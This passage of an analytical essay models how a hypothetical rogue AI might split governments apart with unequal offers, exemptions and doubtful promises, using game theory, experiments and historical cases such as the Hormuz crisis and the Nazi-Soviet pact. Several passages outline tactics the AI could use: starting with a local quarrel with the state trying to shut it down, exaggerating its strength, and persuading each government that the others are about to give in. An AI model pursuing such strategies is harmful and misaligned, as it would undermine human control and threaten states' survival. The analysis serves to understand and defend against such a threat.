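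The ranking changes if only participants benefit from cooperation. Chan finds that an agent's importance then matters too, and that the principal should start with agents who value cooperation little relative to what they contribute to the others. A rogue AI trying to break up a group of states that shared defences only among themselves might start with a member that valued cooperation little but supplied much of the technology.

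Better coordination does not always protect the agents. Genicot and Ray (2006), in *Contracts and externalities*, deliberately ruled out coordination failure. In their model, an agent who stays out of a contract does better the more others stay out too. The principal still gets its way. It first makes simultaneous offers to a number of agents, on good though varying terms. Once they have signed and refusal is worth less, it deals with the rest one at a time, on much worse terms. If it can return to agents who have refused, they may be able to delay it, but not for ever.

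The three-state example follows the same pattern when defeating the resistance is worth 12 to the AI. A gets 9, and B and C get almost nothing. A has no reason to regret its choice, so talking to B and C beforehand would not have changed its mind unless they could have offered it something better.

### Laboratory tests

These models assume that people reason several steps ahead and accept any offer that leaves them slightly better off, but students in experiments often don't.

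In *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) had a seller offer two buyers payments to sign exclusive contracts. If either signed, the competitor stayed out. Both buyers did better if both refused. When the seller had to offer the buyers the same terms, letting them have a non-binding discussion first made exclusion less likely, and sellers responded with more generous offers. When sellers could offer different terms to buyers who could talk, they made more divide-and-conquer offers, and exclusion became more likely than under equal terms.

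Unequal terms made little difference when buyers could not communicate, presumably because distrust already led them to accept the seller's offers. This suggests that unequal offers would be most useful to an AI when governments are already in contact. Landeo and Spier also found more exclusion when a human seller chose the payments than when the experimenters fixed them in advance.

Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011), in *Naked exclusion in the lab*, added offers made to the buyers in turn. They ran 20 rounds with 198 students in Copenhagen, in groups of one seller and two buyers who could not talk to each other. If both buyers refused, each earned 500 points and the seller earned 50. If either accepted, each buyer earned 165 plus any payment they had accepted, and the seller earned 500 minus the payments. Exclusion therefore reduced each buyer's earnings by 335 points, before any payment.

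| Form of the offers | How often exclusion succeeded | Average cost to a successful seller |
|---|---|---|
| At once, equal | 53% | 286 |
| At once, unequal allowed | 59% | 254 |
| In turn, first offer visible to the second buyer | 81% | 248 |
| In turn, first offer hidden from the second buyer | 74% | 261 |

In theory, exclusion should have succeeded every time in the last three rows, and in the last two it should have cost a point at most. The students were harder to buy off than the theory predicts, and they were right to be. When the second buyer could see the first offer, first buyers refused every payment of 35 or less. They accepted 43 per cent of payments from 36 to 135, 63 per cent of those from 136 to 235, and 82 per cent of those from 236 to 335.

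About half of all first refusals led to a second one, although in theory a first refusal is pointless because the seller will pay the second buyer enough to accept. Sellers often offered the second buyer too little, and second buyers turned down a quarter of the offers that would have left them better off than a joint refusal. Based on these averages, a first buyer who refused could expect about 329 points, so it made sense to turn down any payment below about 164.

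Sellers who made simultaneous divide-and-conquer offers, with more than 335 for one buyer and little or nothing for the other, earned 119 points on average. Those who made other offers earned 183, because they could often rely on the buyers' distrust of each other. An AI that knew how little governments trusted one another might likewise give up less by making modest offers to all of them than by making a very large one to a single state.

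Past cooperation may also help buyers resist exclusion. In an earlier set of sessions, Boone and colleagues had every group play the equal-offer game first. After that, making offers to buyers one at a time increased exclusion only if the second buyer could not see the first buyer's terms. They suggest that buyers who had done well together came to expect the same in later games.

An experiment by Cason and Mui (2015), in *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, comes closer to coercion. A leader could take money from a victim and share it with a third player, the beneficiary, and failed only if the victim and the beneficiary both resisted. Joint resistance succeeded 15 per cent of the time when the players had only a restricted form of communication, and 58 per cent of the time when they could write to each other freely. The beneficiary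 had to give something up to help the victim, so the messages did more than reassure two players who already wanted the same thing.

Cason and Mui (2014), in *Coordinating Resistance Through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, found that repeated play was a poor substitute for talking and was far from enough on its own to deter leaders. They also ran a repeated version in which every player was a small group, as a government is, and found the same rates of resistance and of attempts to divide as among individuals.

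The students in all these experiments risked only a few euros and faced no threat of physical harm. Refusing an insulting offer is easier when so little is at stake, so the results are better evidence about which conditions help or hinder a coalition than about how often a government would refuse.

### When there is no unequal offer

The phrase "divide and conquer" covers much more than unequal offers. In *Divide and Conquer*, Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010) use it for a family of related tactics, with examples from labour law, imperialism, litigation and international law. They classify these tactics by the game the targets are playing, which may be a stag hunt or a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end.

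A coercer can also undermine cooperation when states face a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states play the earlier game round after round, earning 3 each while both resist. If one deals, it gets x in that round, and both get 1 in every later round. When x is 4, cooperation can last if the chance of another round is at least one-third. If the AI raises x to 7, that chance must be at least two-thirds. The AI could instead persuade the states that few rounds remain. A government that expects the AI to be unbeatable within a year has little reason to protect its reputation as an ally.

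A coercer can divide its targets even without offering them anything. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models an attacker that moves against one victim while a second watches. The second victim can see whether the first fights before deciding whether to join, so neither has to fear fighting alone by mistake. If both know they are targets, they resist together. The attacker succeeds because the second victim can't tell whether the attack is a local quarrel or the start of a campaign.

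The bystander joins the fight if it is likely enough to be next to justify the losses from fighting. Suppose it would lose 10 if conquered, while joining would mean losing 3 plus a one-in-five chance of conquest, for an expected loss of 5. It should then join if it thinks it is more likely than not to be next. Che and colleagues show that higher losses from attacking can make division easier, because an attacker who accepts high losses seems to have some special reason for choosing its first victim. In a simple version of their model, the gains from conquest range from 0 to 1. If the attacker loses 0.2 by attacking, the bystander's chance of being next is about 67 per cent, and it joins. If the attacker loses 0.5, the chance is about 33 per cent, and the bystander can stay out.

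An AI that sent demands to every government at once would lose this advantage. It might do better to start with a quarrel that looked local, perhaps with the country that had trained it and was now trying to shut it down. But states that all know they are targets will resist together only if the attacker has nothing to offer those that stand aside. If the AI could credibly promise to spare a state that stayed out of the conflict, that state might accept even though it knew it was a target.

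### Secrecy, numbers and final offers

The first section of the three-state example assumed that B could see the AI's offer to A. An AI that negotiates with each government in private may lose this advantage. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) shows that divide-and-conquer offers can't arise in equilibrium when offers are private and an agent who receives a surprising offer doesn't change its beliefs about the others' offers. If B can't see that A has an offer too good to refuse, the offer does nothing to discourage B, so the AI has no reason to make it. Landeo and Spier also found in their experiment that secret offers made it harder for the seller to exclude profitably.

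Some secrecy can still help the principal. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* reports Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport's finding that a principal can cut its costs by keeping agents unsure of their place in the order. An AI might therefore announce that some governments had already received generous terms, without saying which ones. Governments could tell each other what they had been offered, but each would have to trust the others to be honest.

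The targets also have to know how many of them must resist for resistance to succeed. Suppose B thinks there is a two-thirds chance that all three states are needed and a one-third chance that two are enough. After A has accepted, fighting alongside C is worth only 3 to B, so the AI's simultaneous offers must total about 12 instead of 18. The AI so has a motive to exaggerate its strength. Among nearly two hundred governments, a small one may also conclude that its own choice hardly matters. Segal shows that when there are many agents and each has a small chance of failing to respond, almost none of them can expect to decide the outcome alone.

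When the AI approaches states in turn, it can pay them almost nothing only if it can make its offers final. Rasmusen and colleagues acknowledge that otherwise a customer whose signature was essential could demand all of the monopoly's profits. In the three-state example, if A refused, B and C could each ask for far more than 9, and the AI might give up, in which case A would have been right to refuse. Haggling may also explain the high payments in Copenhagen. Boone and colleagues calculate that if seller and buyer split the gains from each deal equally, the first buyer should get about 196 points. The average first offers were close to that, at 182 and 186.

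A government also has to believe that the AI will keep its promise. If A thinks the AI is only 50% likely to do so, the AI has to promise A more than 18 to outweigh a victory worth 9.

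## Exemptions sold one country at a time

A state that buys an exemption gets safety for itself and often an advantage over the states that remain under threat. Governments have bought exemptions even when they could have joined others in refusing. They did so when the Barbary corsairs demanded tribute, when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, and when the United States raised its tariffs in 2025.

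### Tribute to the Barbary states

For about three centuries, corsairs from Morocco, Algiers, Tunis and Tripoli captured merchant ships in the Mediterranean and the nearby Atlantic, and ransomed or enslaved their crews. The corsairs raided with their rulers' permission, and European governments bought peace from each ruler separately with money, naval supplies or gifts. Ships from a country at peace with a ruler carried passes to show his corsairs, so he could spare one country's ships while seizing another's in the same waters.

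American ships lost the protection of British passes at independence, and Algiers captured two of them in 1785. In 1786 Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, drafted a plan for a joint patrol by the countries at war with the corsairs. He proposed about six frigates and as many smaller vessels, half of them always at sea. The patrol would begin off Algiers. Each member would contribute a quota, and a committee of ambassadors at one European court would run the operation. The members would refuse to pay for peace and would guarantee it to one another.

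By Jefferson's later account, Portugal, Naples, Venice, Malta, Denmark and Sweden looked favourably on the plan, though their envoys worried that France would help the corsairs, openly or in secret. The plan failed in America because Congress could only ask the states for money, the states were ignoring its requests, and Congress would not promise a frigate it couldn't pay for. John Adams, the American minister in London, had favoured paying tribute. He reckoned the country was losing a million pounds a year in trade to avoid a single payment of £200,000.

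The strongest naval powers did not want the patrol. Lord Sheffield, a British politician, wrote in 1783 that the Barbary states were an obvious advantage to the great maritime powers, because without them the small Italian states would carry much more of the trade. Benjamin Franklin reported a saying among London merchants that if Algiers did not exist, it would be worth England's while to build one.

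A hypothetical example shows why a protected state might think this way. Suppose British merchants earn 10 a year in the Mediterranean when every country's ships are safe, and 14 when corsairs keep competitors away. Britain keeps 12 if it pays 2 in tribute, but 9 if it spends 1 on a successful patrol. It should prefer tribute even though the patrol is cheaper, and the other states would have to pay it more than 3 to change its mind.

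One state's peace could harm another, as a truce between Portugal and Algiers did in 1793. Portuguese warships had been keeping Algerian corsairs out of the Atlantic, which also protected American ships for free. The patrol ended after Britain helped arrange the truce, and within months the corsairs had taken eleven American ships and more than a hundred sailors. British officials said they wanted to free an ally's navy for the war with France, but many Americans suspected them of wanting to hurt a competitor. In 1795 the United States agreed to pay Algiers about $642,500, plus naval supplies every year.

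Britain, then, was better off buying peace separately, so its choice was not a failure of coordination. The smaller states came closer to a stag hunt, since several would have joined if they had been sure of France and of one another. Adams's calculation that tribute would cost the United States less than war was sound until the country built a navy. American warships forced Algiers to give up tribute in 1815.

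States would have less reason to act as Britain did if survival were at stake. British merchants gained when American cargoes failed to arrive, but Britain would gain little from the destruction of the United States if it made the AI responsible stronger. A government that feared its neighbour more than the AI might still see an advantage in that neighbour's destruction. The corsairs also relied on robbing ships, so they could never sell peace to every country. A rogue AI would not have this limit and could offer every state an exemption until it no longer needed any of them.

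### Passage through the Strait of Hormuz

About a fifth of the world's oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran closed the strait on 2 March, according to Chatham House's *How to keep the Strait of Hormuz open in the long term* (2026), then laid mines, bombed ships and charged for passage. Iran regarded the attacks as a threat to its existence, and control of the strait gave it some protection. But Iran was now also coercing many countries that relied on the strait and had taken no part in the attacks.

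By 12 March Iran had let ships from some countries through the Strait of Hormuz, and on 19 March its lawmakers proposed fees, according to Annahar's *Inside the 2026 Hormuz crisis* (2026). The foreign minister named China, Russia, India, Iraq and Pakistan as friendly nations whose ships could cross. A member of parliament said Iran was charging some vessels $2 million, though Al-Monitor's *From France to India* (2026) notes that it was unclear which ships, if any, had paid. Traffic fell from about 130 ships a day in February to six a day in March.

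At the same time, countries were organizing a joint response. On 21 March more than 20 countries said they were ready to help secure the strait after the war, and on 2 April Britain held talks on how to reopen it. Reports put the number of countries involved between 35 and more than 60, perhaps because some counted every country that attended and others only those willing to contribute. The agenda covered diplomacy, sanctions and the conditions for possible military action.

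Several governments pursued both courses at once. At the British conference, India called freedom of navigation non-negotiable. *India and the Crisis of Hormuz Governance* (Raja Mohan, 2026) describes how India was also quietly arranging with Iran for some of its own ships to pass. Eight Indian vessels had crossed by early April. Japan was considering whether to join the British talks when one of its tankers got through. France took part in the talks, and a ship belonging to the French company CMA CGM crossed around the same time, though it isn't clear that the French government had negotiated its passage. Pakistan obtained permission for 20 more ships, and the Philippines received a promise of safe passage after a call between its foreign minister and Iran's.

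Asian countries bought most of the oil that passed through the strait, but they never formed a common front. ThePrint's *Asian nations jockey for leverage to re-open Strait of Hormuz* (2026) attributes this partly to a lack of trust, especially between China and Japan. European governments, by contrast, had consulted one another closely. A few days after the British talks, a resolution by Bahrain and other Gulf states on protecting shipping failed in the UN Security Council.

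The ceasefire of 7 April did not restore normal traffic, and on 13 April the United States began its own blockade of Iran. Later that spring, Iranian state television said that European countries had begun negotiating passage with the navy of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's parallel military. L'Orient Today's *Iran reports talks with European countries to cross Strait of Hormuz* (2026) also quotes a senior Iranian lawmaker as saying that only parties cooperating with Iran would benefit from its new traffic system. He said the route would remain closed to operators involved in an American mission to guide stranded ships out. A shipowner who accepted American help could therefore lose the chance to buy passage from Iran.

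In June an interim deal between Washington and Tehran partly reopened the strait. The deal collapsed in early July after Iran fired on ships using a channel it had not approved, as MarineLink's *Oman Proposes Voluntary Hormuz Transit Fee Plan* (2026) recounts. The United States reimposed its blockade on 14 July. The next day only nine ships visibly crossed, most of them on Iran's route, according to MarineLink's *Hormuz Crossings Decline as US Renews Iran Blockade* (2026).

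The United States also briefly considered selling protection. Michigan Public's *The U.S. is set to reinstate a blockade over the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that President Trump proposed a 20 per cent toll on cargo to pay for American security in the strait. Britain, Australia and Brazil rejected the idea, according to Iran International, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Trump had dropped it. Governments found it easier to unite against that toll than against Iran's, perhaps because they didn't expect the American navy to fire on ships that refused to pay.

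Oman, which controls the opposite shore, tried to replace the separate bargains with a common arrangement. In July it offered Iran a plan, backed by Gulf states, with voluntary fees and no sole Iranian control. This was closer to a joint settlement, but it left out some of the countries whose ships used the strait. In August Iran's military said it had agreed to share revenue with Oman (gCaptain, *Iran, Oman Agree to Share Strait of Hormuz Revenue*, 2026). By mid-November the two countries had an understanding on shipping routes, but Hilotin found no evidence that a permanent agreement had taken effect (*Iran, Oman move closer to Hormuz shipping 'deal'*, 2026).

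In early December, Iran still refused to reopen the strait to normal shipping unless the United States lifted its blockade and ended the war. The Revolutionary Guards said that three tankers struck mines on 1 December while leaving by a route Iran had not authorised, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Three oil tankers sink in Hormuz*. Crossings by ships with their transponders on had fallen to roughly eight a day, 6 per cent of the pre-war average of about 138, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). Those counts overstate the closure because they miss ships that switch off their transponders. Tan (2026), in *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*, reported in September that Gulf producers were still exporting oil on such ships. An estimate from early December put the flow of oil at 10 to 12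 million barrels a day, compared with about 20 million before the war.

Distrust was only part of the reason so many governments bargained alone. A joint operation to reopen the strait would have been dangerous and might well have failed. President Macron of France called one unrealistic, Chatham House concluded that force could not open the strait, and two weeks of American bombing in July did not break Iran's hold on it. In the two-state game, this means joint resistance had a low value. A government short of fuel could get a tanker through within days by asking Iran, and it gave up little by also joining a British conference. Most of the governments that did this probably served their own interests well.

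However, their deals weakened the common position. Raja Mohan argues that India's private arrangements undermined its stand on international law and left the country dependent on others' decisions. China buys more than 80 per cent of Iran's oil exports, so it had more economic leverage over Iran than any other customer. Iran exempted Chinese ships early, which gave China less reason to use that leverage.

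A government could test Iran's promise of safe passage with one tanker before risking another. It could also learn from failures, as on 18 April, when Iranian gunboats fired on an Indian tanker that had clearance to cross. A state that made a deal with a rogue AI for its survival might not get a second chance if the AI broke its promise. It might also find it harder to negotiate while attending a coalition's meetings, as India did, if the AI could read its messages and offered the exemption only to states that stayed out of the coalition.

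### The American tariffs of 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced new tariffs on imports from more than 60 countries. Share prices plunged, and within days he suspended the tariffs for 90 days and said he would pursue 90 deals in that time. Mavroidis (2025), of the research institute Bruegel, describes how governments rushed to negotiate with the White House instead of forming a coalition. Britain, Vietnam, Indonesia, the Philippines, Japan, South Korea and the European Union made separate deals. They offered concessions, including $550 billion of investment from Japan, and got practically nothing in return except relief from some of the new tariffs.

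A wargame had pointed to this outcome two weeks before the announcement. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, ran it on 17 March 2025 with former trade officials and other experts. In *Game Over?*, Kilcrease and Gertz describe five teams, representing the United States, China, Europe, North America without the United States, and the rest of the world. Over three turns, set between April 2025 and October 2026, the organisers raised American tariffs and added disputes over security. The teams other than the United States could retaliate, bargain or make deals that excluded it.

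No strong bloc formed against the American team. The Europe and North America teams held back from retaliation at first and looked for deals, partly because they needed the American market, which in reality accounts for more than 75 per cent of Canadian and Mexican trade. Kilcrease and Gertz also point out that a country that settles alone gains an advantage over competitors that can't get such good terms, and they compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. The players could see that separate deals would make their countries more dependent on the United States and easier to coerce later.

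CNAS ran the game only once and warns against treating it as a prediction. The design made cooperation easier than it was in reality by putting Britain on a team with the EU, and Canada on a team with Mexico. Britain actually signed its own deal months before the EU did. The teams still didn't unite against the United States, which makes the result a little more convincing.

A simulation by the Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre, suggests that a coalition would have had real leverage. The institute's *EU should lead a strategic coalition to counter US trade threats* proposed joint counter-tariffs by the EU, Canada, Mexico, Brazil and South Korea, which together buy more than half of American goods exports. In the simulation, these tariffs raised the economic cost to the United States by 34 per cent compared with no retaliation, nearly 60 per cent of the effect of retaliation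 by the whole world. Countries that retaliated alone achieved less and could do themselves serious harm, especially Canada and Mexico.

The simulation measures harm to the United States, not the chance that its government would back down. Mavroidis thinks falling share prices were the most likely reason for the April suspension, so economic pain may well have influenced Trump. But each coalition member would have had to bear its own losses while hoping that no partner accepted a private offer. Washington had also promised swift retaliation against governments that joined forces to confront it.

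Given those incentives, a separate deal was probably the better choice for most governments, even if all of them might have done better by retaliating together. The deals were not always good, though. The Philippines made one and still faced a higher tariff in August than Trump had announced in April. Few governments tried even the easier forms of resistance. Ten members of the World Trade Organization had filed complaints there against Trump's first-term steel and aluminium tariffs, but by October 2025 only China, Canada and Brazil had done so against the new tariffs.

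China was the main exception because it was strong enough to retaliate alone. It had a huge domestic market and supplied most of the world's processed rare earths, metals that American manufacturers needed. It could also expect less from a deal, since Washington was seeking other countries' help against it. Both sides raised their tariffs above 100 per cent before agreeing to a truce in May 2025. China came closest to being a state that can win alone and therefore hold out for full value, although the truce left many of its goods facing a 30 per cent tariff.

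The EU's 27 members acted as one because their treaties give the EU control over trade policy. Even a member that relied heavily on American customers could not sign its own tariff deal. But the EU as a whole still made a separate deal with Washington. It suspended its planned retaliation and left its anti-coercion law unused, instead of leading the coalition that the Kiel Institute had proposed.

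Governments might resist more strongly if their survival or independence were at stake. In the CNAS game, the Europe team responded to American military exercises around Greenland by calling them a demonstration of NATO's strength, so that trade talks could continue. But the players said more open provocations could make this impossible. Kilcrease and Gertz think a government could lose its political mandate to negotiate if its sovereignty were threatened, even if walking away would be economically disastrous. A rogue AI that demanded territory might meet the same refusal, while one that asked only for electricity and server farms could seem more like a trading partner with harsh terms. But a government that regretted the bargain might have no way to take the infrastructure back.

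## Whether a separate deal would be kept

A government that gives a rogue AI a server farm gets only a promise in return. Whether this is a good trade depends on what the AI will want to do after the government has given up control of the server farm.

### Why bargains break

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. One of his answers is the commitment problem. In his example, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a promise that the other should believe. The problem remains even if each knows exactly what the other wants, and repeated dealings don't solve it, because the one who gets shot can't retaliate later.

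The problem is worse when one side must give up a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. Fearon explains that the Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. The Soviet Union then attacked, and Finland lost territory but stayed independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania let Soviet garrisons in during autumn 1939, and the Soviet Union annexed all three in 1940.

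*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models what happens when a coercer keeps making demands. The coercer and its target divide territory over repeated rounds. In each round the coercer demands a new division, and the target either accepts it or fights a war that eliminates one of them. The more territory the coercer already holds, the more likely it is to win a war, so it demands the most that the target will give up without fighting.

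Suppose each side starts with half the territory, and the coercer's chance of winning a war equals its share. Each round matters 90 per cent as much to the target as the one before, and a war would cost it a tenth of the value of owning all the territory for ever. If territory had no effect on power, the coercer would take an extra 10 per cent of the total and stop. Since territory does affect power, the target foresees that conceding will lead to further demands, and it gives up only 1 per cent in the first round. It then gives up another 1 per cent each round, which is never a mistake because no single slice is worth a war, and after 50 rounds it has nothing left.

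Bargaining doesn't always end this way. If extra territory changes the odds of victory only a little, concessions tend to lead to a stable, roughly even division. If it changes them a lot, the side that starts out weaker loses everything or nearly everything.

In Fearon's model, war breaks out when even a small concession would cause a sudden jump in power, as when an army crosses a river. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism explains several kinds of war. The side that is about to become stronger has to promise the other a generous share of the future, but both know that it will later do better by keeping that share for itself. When war would destroy 20 per cent of what is at stake, a patient state should fight now if waiting would cut its chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

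### An AI that keeps growing

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI systems to gain power quickly: they improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes acquire new abilities suddenly, and they can help to build their own successors. Sudden gains are the most dangerous for bargaining, because gradual ones leave room for the small adjustments that keep the peace in Fearon's model. Negotiations would likely cover an AI's right to improve itself and people's ability to switch it off, and concessions on either would shift power. Even a compromise that allows a little self-improvement would make the AI stronger in the next round of negotiations.

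Goldstein treats humanity as a single party. With many governments, a separate deal is harder to enforce, because state A's deal with the AI weakens the states best placed to punish the AI for breaking its promise to A. The signatories of a joint settlement could at least still enforce it together.

Fearon points out that a rising power can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. A rogue AI might offer to keep all its servers where governments could destroy them. But it would be very hard for the governments to establish that it had no copies elsewhere.

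Strength also makes a coercer's promises less believable. In a survey experiment, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, 2021) asked Americans about an imaginary dispute with China. When China was more powerful in the scenario, people found its threats more credible but its assurances of restraint less so. They found the assurances more credible when China had shown restraint after earlier demands. Pauly (*The Art of Coercion*, 2025) calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma, and notes that stronger coercers have achieved their aims only 36 per cent of the time.

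Targets may also doubt that a coercer can keep its promise. Pauly observes that a government facing several coercers may fear that satisfying one won't stop another from punishing it. A rogue AI could have this problem if it were made up of many systems or were about to replace itself with a better version.

A new rogue AI would have no record of restraint, though it could build one by treating its first partners well. That record would be weak evidence of what it would do once it no longer needed partners. The conquistadors' local allies benefited from the alliance at first, but the Spanish later subjugated them too. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme after 2003 with American assurances that Washington would not seek to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. In 2011 the United States intervened against him, and Cebul and colleagues think this arguably broke those assurances.

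These arguments make a strong case that no government should believe a rogue AI's promise of lasting safety, but they don't show that every government should refuse a deal.

### Reasons to deal anyway

An advanced AI might keep a promise to spare a country even if it had only a slight preference for keeping its word, because the population would use very little of what the AI could eventually command. But crushing a weak country may also take little effort. Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power, because an AI loses less by fighting as its advantage over humans grows, until conflict resembles a person stepping on an ant-hill. In Fearon's model, a tiny state can survive because it isn't worth a war, but only if it sets the terms. A state that can only accept or refuse offers eventually gives up its last territory without a fight.

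The AI could also deliver some benefits in advance. Shulman's example was technology that a government could check at once. A vaccine against the AI's own pathogen would be another, since the AI couldn't easily undo people's immunity. But it could still make a different pathogen, and nobody can deliver ten years of safety in advance. Powerful technology might even put its new owner in danger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems could lead states to attack a rival about to develop superintelligence. The neighbours of a state that the AI was arming might attack it for the same reason.

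The best reason to accept a doubtful promise is that the alternative may be worse. Pauly points out that an assurance need not be fully credible to work, because every concession is partly a bet that the coercer will hold back. Suppose a deal is worth 6 to a state if the AI keeps it, successful resistance is worth 10, and a broken deal or failed resistance is worth 0. If resistance has a 50 per cent chance of success, it is worth 5 on average, so the deal is better only if the AI is more than 83 per cent likely to keep it. If other states defect and the chance of success falls to 20 per cent, the deal is better if the AI is more than 33 per cent likely to keep it, even though the AI is no more trustworthy than before.

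Benefits delivered in advance matter more when the coalition is weak. If the state receives 1 of the 6 at once and keeps it whatever happens, the required trust falls from 33 to 20 per cent when resistance has a 20 per cent chance of success, but only from 83 to 80 per cent when it has an even chance.

Suppose five states differ in how much they trust the AI. Resistance has a 50 per cent chance of success if they all take part, and each state that drops out lowers that chance by 10 percentage points. The most trusting state decides first.

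| State | Chance of success when it decides | Trust in the AI needed to deal | Trust it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 83% | 90% |
| B | 40% | 67% | 70% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 55% |
| D | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| E | 10% | 17% | 20% |

All five states deal, although four of them would have refused while the coalition was intact. E deals even though it thinks the AI will probably betray it. If A's trust had been 80 per cent instead of 90, no state would have left. The example leaves out the chance that the remaining states win without the one that dealt. Including that chance would make dealing more tempting.

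Distrust of the AI therefore protects a coalition only while the coalition looks strong. The AI may find it hard to prove that it will keep its word, but it doesn't need to prove this if it can persuade each government that the others are about to give in.

### The Nazi-Soviet pact

The pact that Germany and the Soviet Union signed on 23 August 1939 is a useful test case because the Soviet Union had strong reason to distrust Germany. Hitler had denounced Bolshevism for years, and he had broken the promises he made at Munich in less than six months. The Soviet Union had spent much of the 1930s seeking collective security agreements. It turned to Germany after talks with Britain and France on mutual assistance failed, according to *Nazi-Soviet Pact of 1939*.

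In *The German-Soviet Non-Aggression Treaty* (German History in Documents and Images), Germany and the Soviet Union agreed that for ten years neither would attack the other or join any group of powers aimed at the other. The Soviet Union was therefore promising to stay out of any coalition against Germany. A secret protocol placed Finland, Estonia, Latvia and eastern Poland in the Soviet sphere and acknowledged Soviet interests in Bessarabia, then part of Romania.

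After the pact, Germany could invade Poland with much less fear of a war on two fronts, and it did so nine days later. As Mallinson notes, the pact also left Hitler free to defeat Britain and France when he chose. Soviet raw materials helped Germany withstand the British blockade. The Soviet Union gained territory and time to rearm. Its troops were in eastern Poland within a month, but it had to trust Germany to keep the peace.

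Stalin seems to have relied on Hitler's interests more than on his word. According to Greenspan, Stalin believed Germany would not fight on two fronts again after losing the First World War that way. The historian Simon Sebag Montefiore, in *Molotov and Soviet diplomacy*, thinks Stalin's essential mistake was to assume Hitler was as cautious as himself and would never invade while Britain was undefeated.

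It was sensible to ask whether Hitler would gain by breaking the pact, but the pact itself helped to remove much of the danger that Stalin was counting on to make him keep it. With little to fear in the east, Germany could concentrate its army against France, which it defeated in six weeks in 1940. By June 1941 Britain was still fighting, but Germany had no land front in the west.

Stalin reportedly received more than 80 warnings of the German attack, according to Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?*. Some came from his own spies, and others from Churchill and Roosevelt, whose motives he distrusted. According to a 2013 review of Gabriel Gorodetsky's book *Grand Delusion*, he suspected Britain because it had refused to commit to a defence pact, supported Finland against him and planned to bomb the Soviet oilfields at Baku. An account on the website Weapons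 and Warfare adds that he believed, rightly, that Britain wanted to draw him into a war with Germany. Governments still resisting a rogue AI would likewise have an obvious motive to warn a state that its deal was about to collapse, and the state might ignore them for that reason.

Stalin may have expected Germany to betray him but misjudged when. Kirill Anderson, in *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, says that the Soviets knew Germany was preparing for war and were getting ready themselves, but that the warnings gave different dates and the intelligence agencies contradicted one another. Germany attacked on 22 June 1941, just under 22 months into the ten-year treaty, and still caught much of the Soviet army and air force unprepared.

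Signing the 1939 pact with Germany may have been more defensible than relying on it for so long. Without a firm commitment from Britain or France, the Soviet Union could have seen so little hope in resistance that even a doubtful German promise seemed better. But the prospects for resistance also depended on Soviet choices, and the deal made them worse for everyone else.

The Soviet Union survived the betrayal partly because it had enough territory to retreat into and could move factories east. It could also turn to Britain, which was still in the war and signed a mutual assistance agreement with it within three weeks. A state betrayed by a rogue AI would need other states that were still resisting and were willing to take it back.

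## Collective resistance as a public good, and the NATO record

States may struggle to keep a coalition going even if none of them wants a separate deal. Successful resistance is a public good because it benefits even governments that contributed nothing, so each would like to free-ride by leaving most of the work to the others. Much of what economists know about free-riding among states comes from studying NATO, the military alliance that the United States, Canada and ten European countries founded in 1949.

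### How allies decide what to spend

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, asked why NATO's smaller members spent a smaller share of their income on defence than the United States did, and why the alliance kept missing its own targets for troops. They thought national interest was enough to explain this, though some people put it down to American moral superiority or a lack of responsibility elsewhere. In their model, a government buys defence until another unit would be worth no more to its own country than it costs. The government counts whatever its allies provide as free defence and ignores the value of its own forces to them.

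Suppose two allies value a total defence of Q at 6 ln Q and 2 ln Q, where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises ever more slowly as Q grows. Each unit costs 1. One more unit is worth about 6/Q to the larger ally and 2/Q to the smaller, so on its own the larger would buy 6 units and the smaller 2. Once they are allied and the larger provides 6, another unit is worth only a third of its cost to the smaller ally, which therefore provides nothing. Together they value another unit at about 8/Q, so they would do best with 8 units, but they end up with only 6, all paid for by the larger ally.

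Olson and Zeckhauser show that the shortfall disappears if allies split the cost of every extra unit in proportion to what it is worth to each of them. Here the larger ally would pay three-quarters and the smaller a quarter, and both would then want 8 units. But the smaller ally would pay 2 in total, and going from 6 units to 8 is worth only about 0.6 to it, so it would rather keep its free 6 units. It might agree to pay a little towards the last two units, which cost 2 and are worth about 1.7 to the larger ally. A contribution of between 0.3 and 0.6 would leave both better off.

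The larger ally can't easily force the smaller one to pay more. It could threaten to stop defending the smaller ally, but if the enemy then conquered that ally, the enemy would be stronger. A leading power in a coalition against a rogue AI would have the same difficulty, since the AI might take over an abandoned partner's server farms and use them.

The smaller ally contributes nothing only because the example leaves out how free defence affects its budget. Free defence frees up money, and a government may spend some of it, or in an all-out war all of it, on more defence. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American mobilisation gave it far more allied strength to rely on. The burden is then no longer lopsided, but the allies together still spend too little on defence, because each government ignores what its effort is worth to the others. If a rogue AI threatened national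 survival, governments that thought they were next would probably also keep up their own defence efforts as their allies did more.

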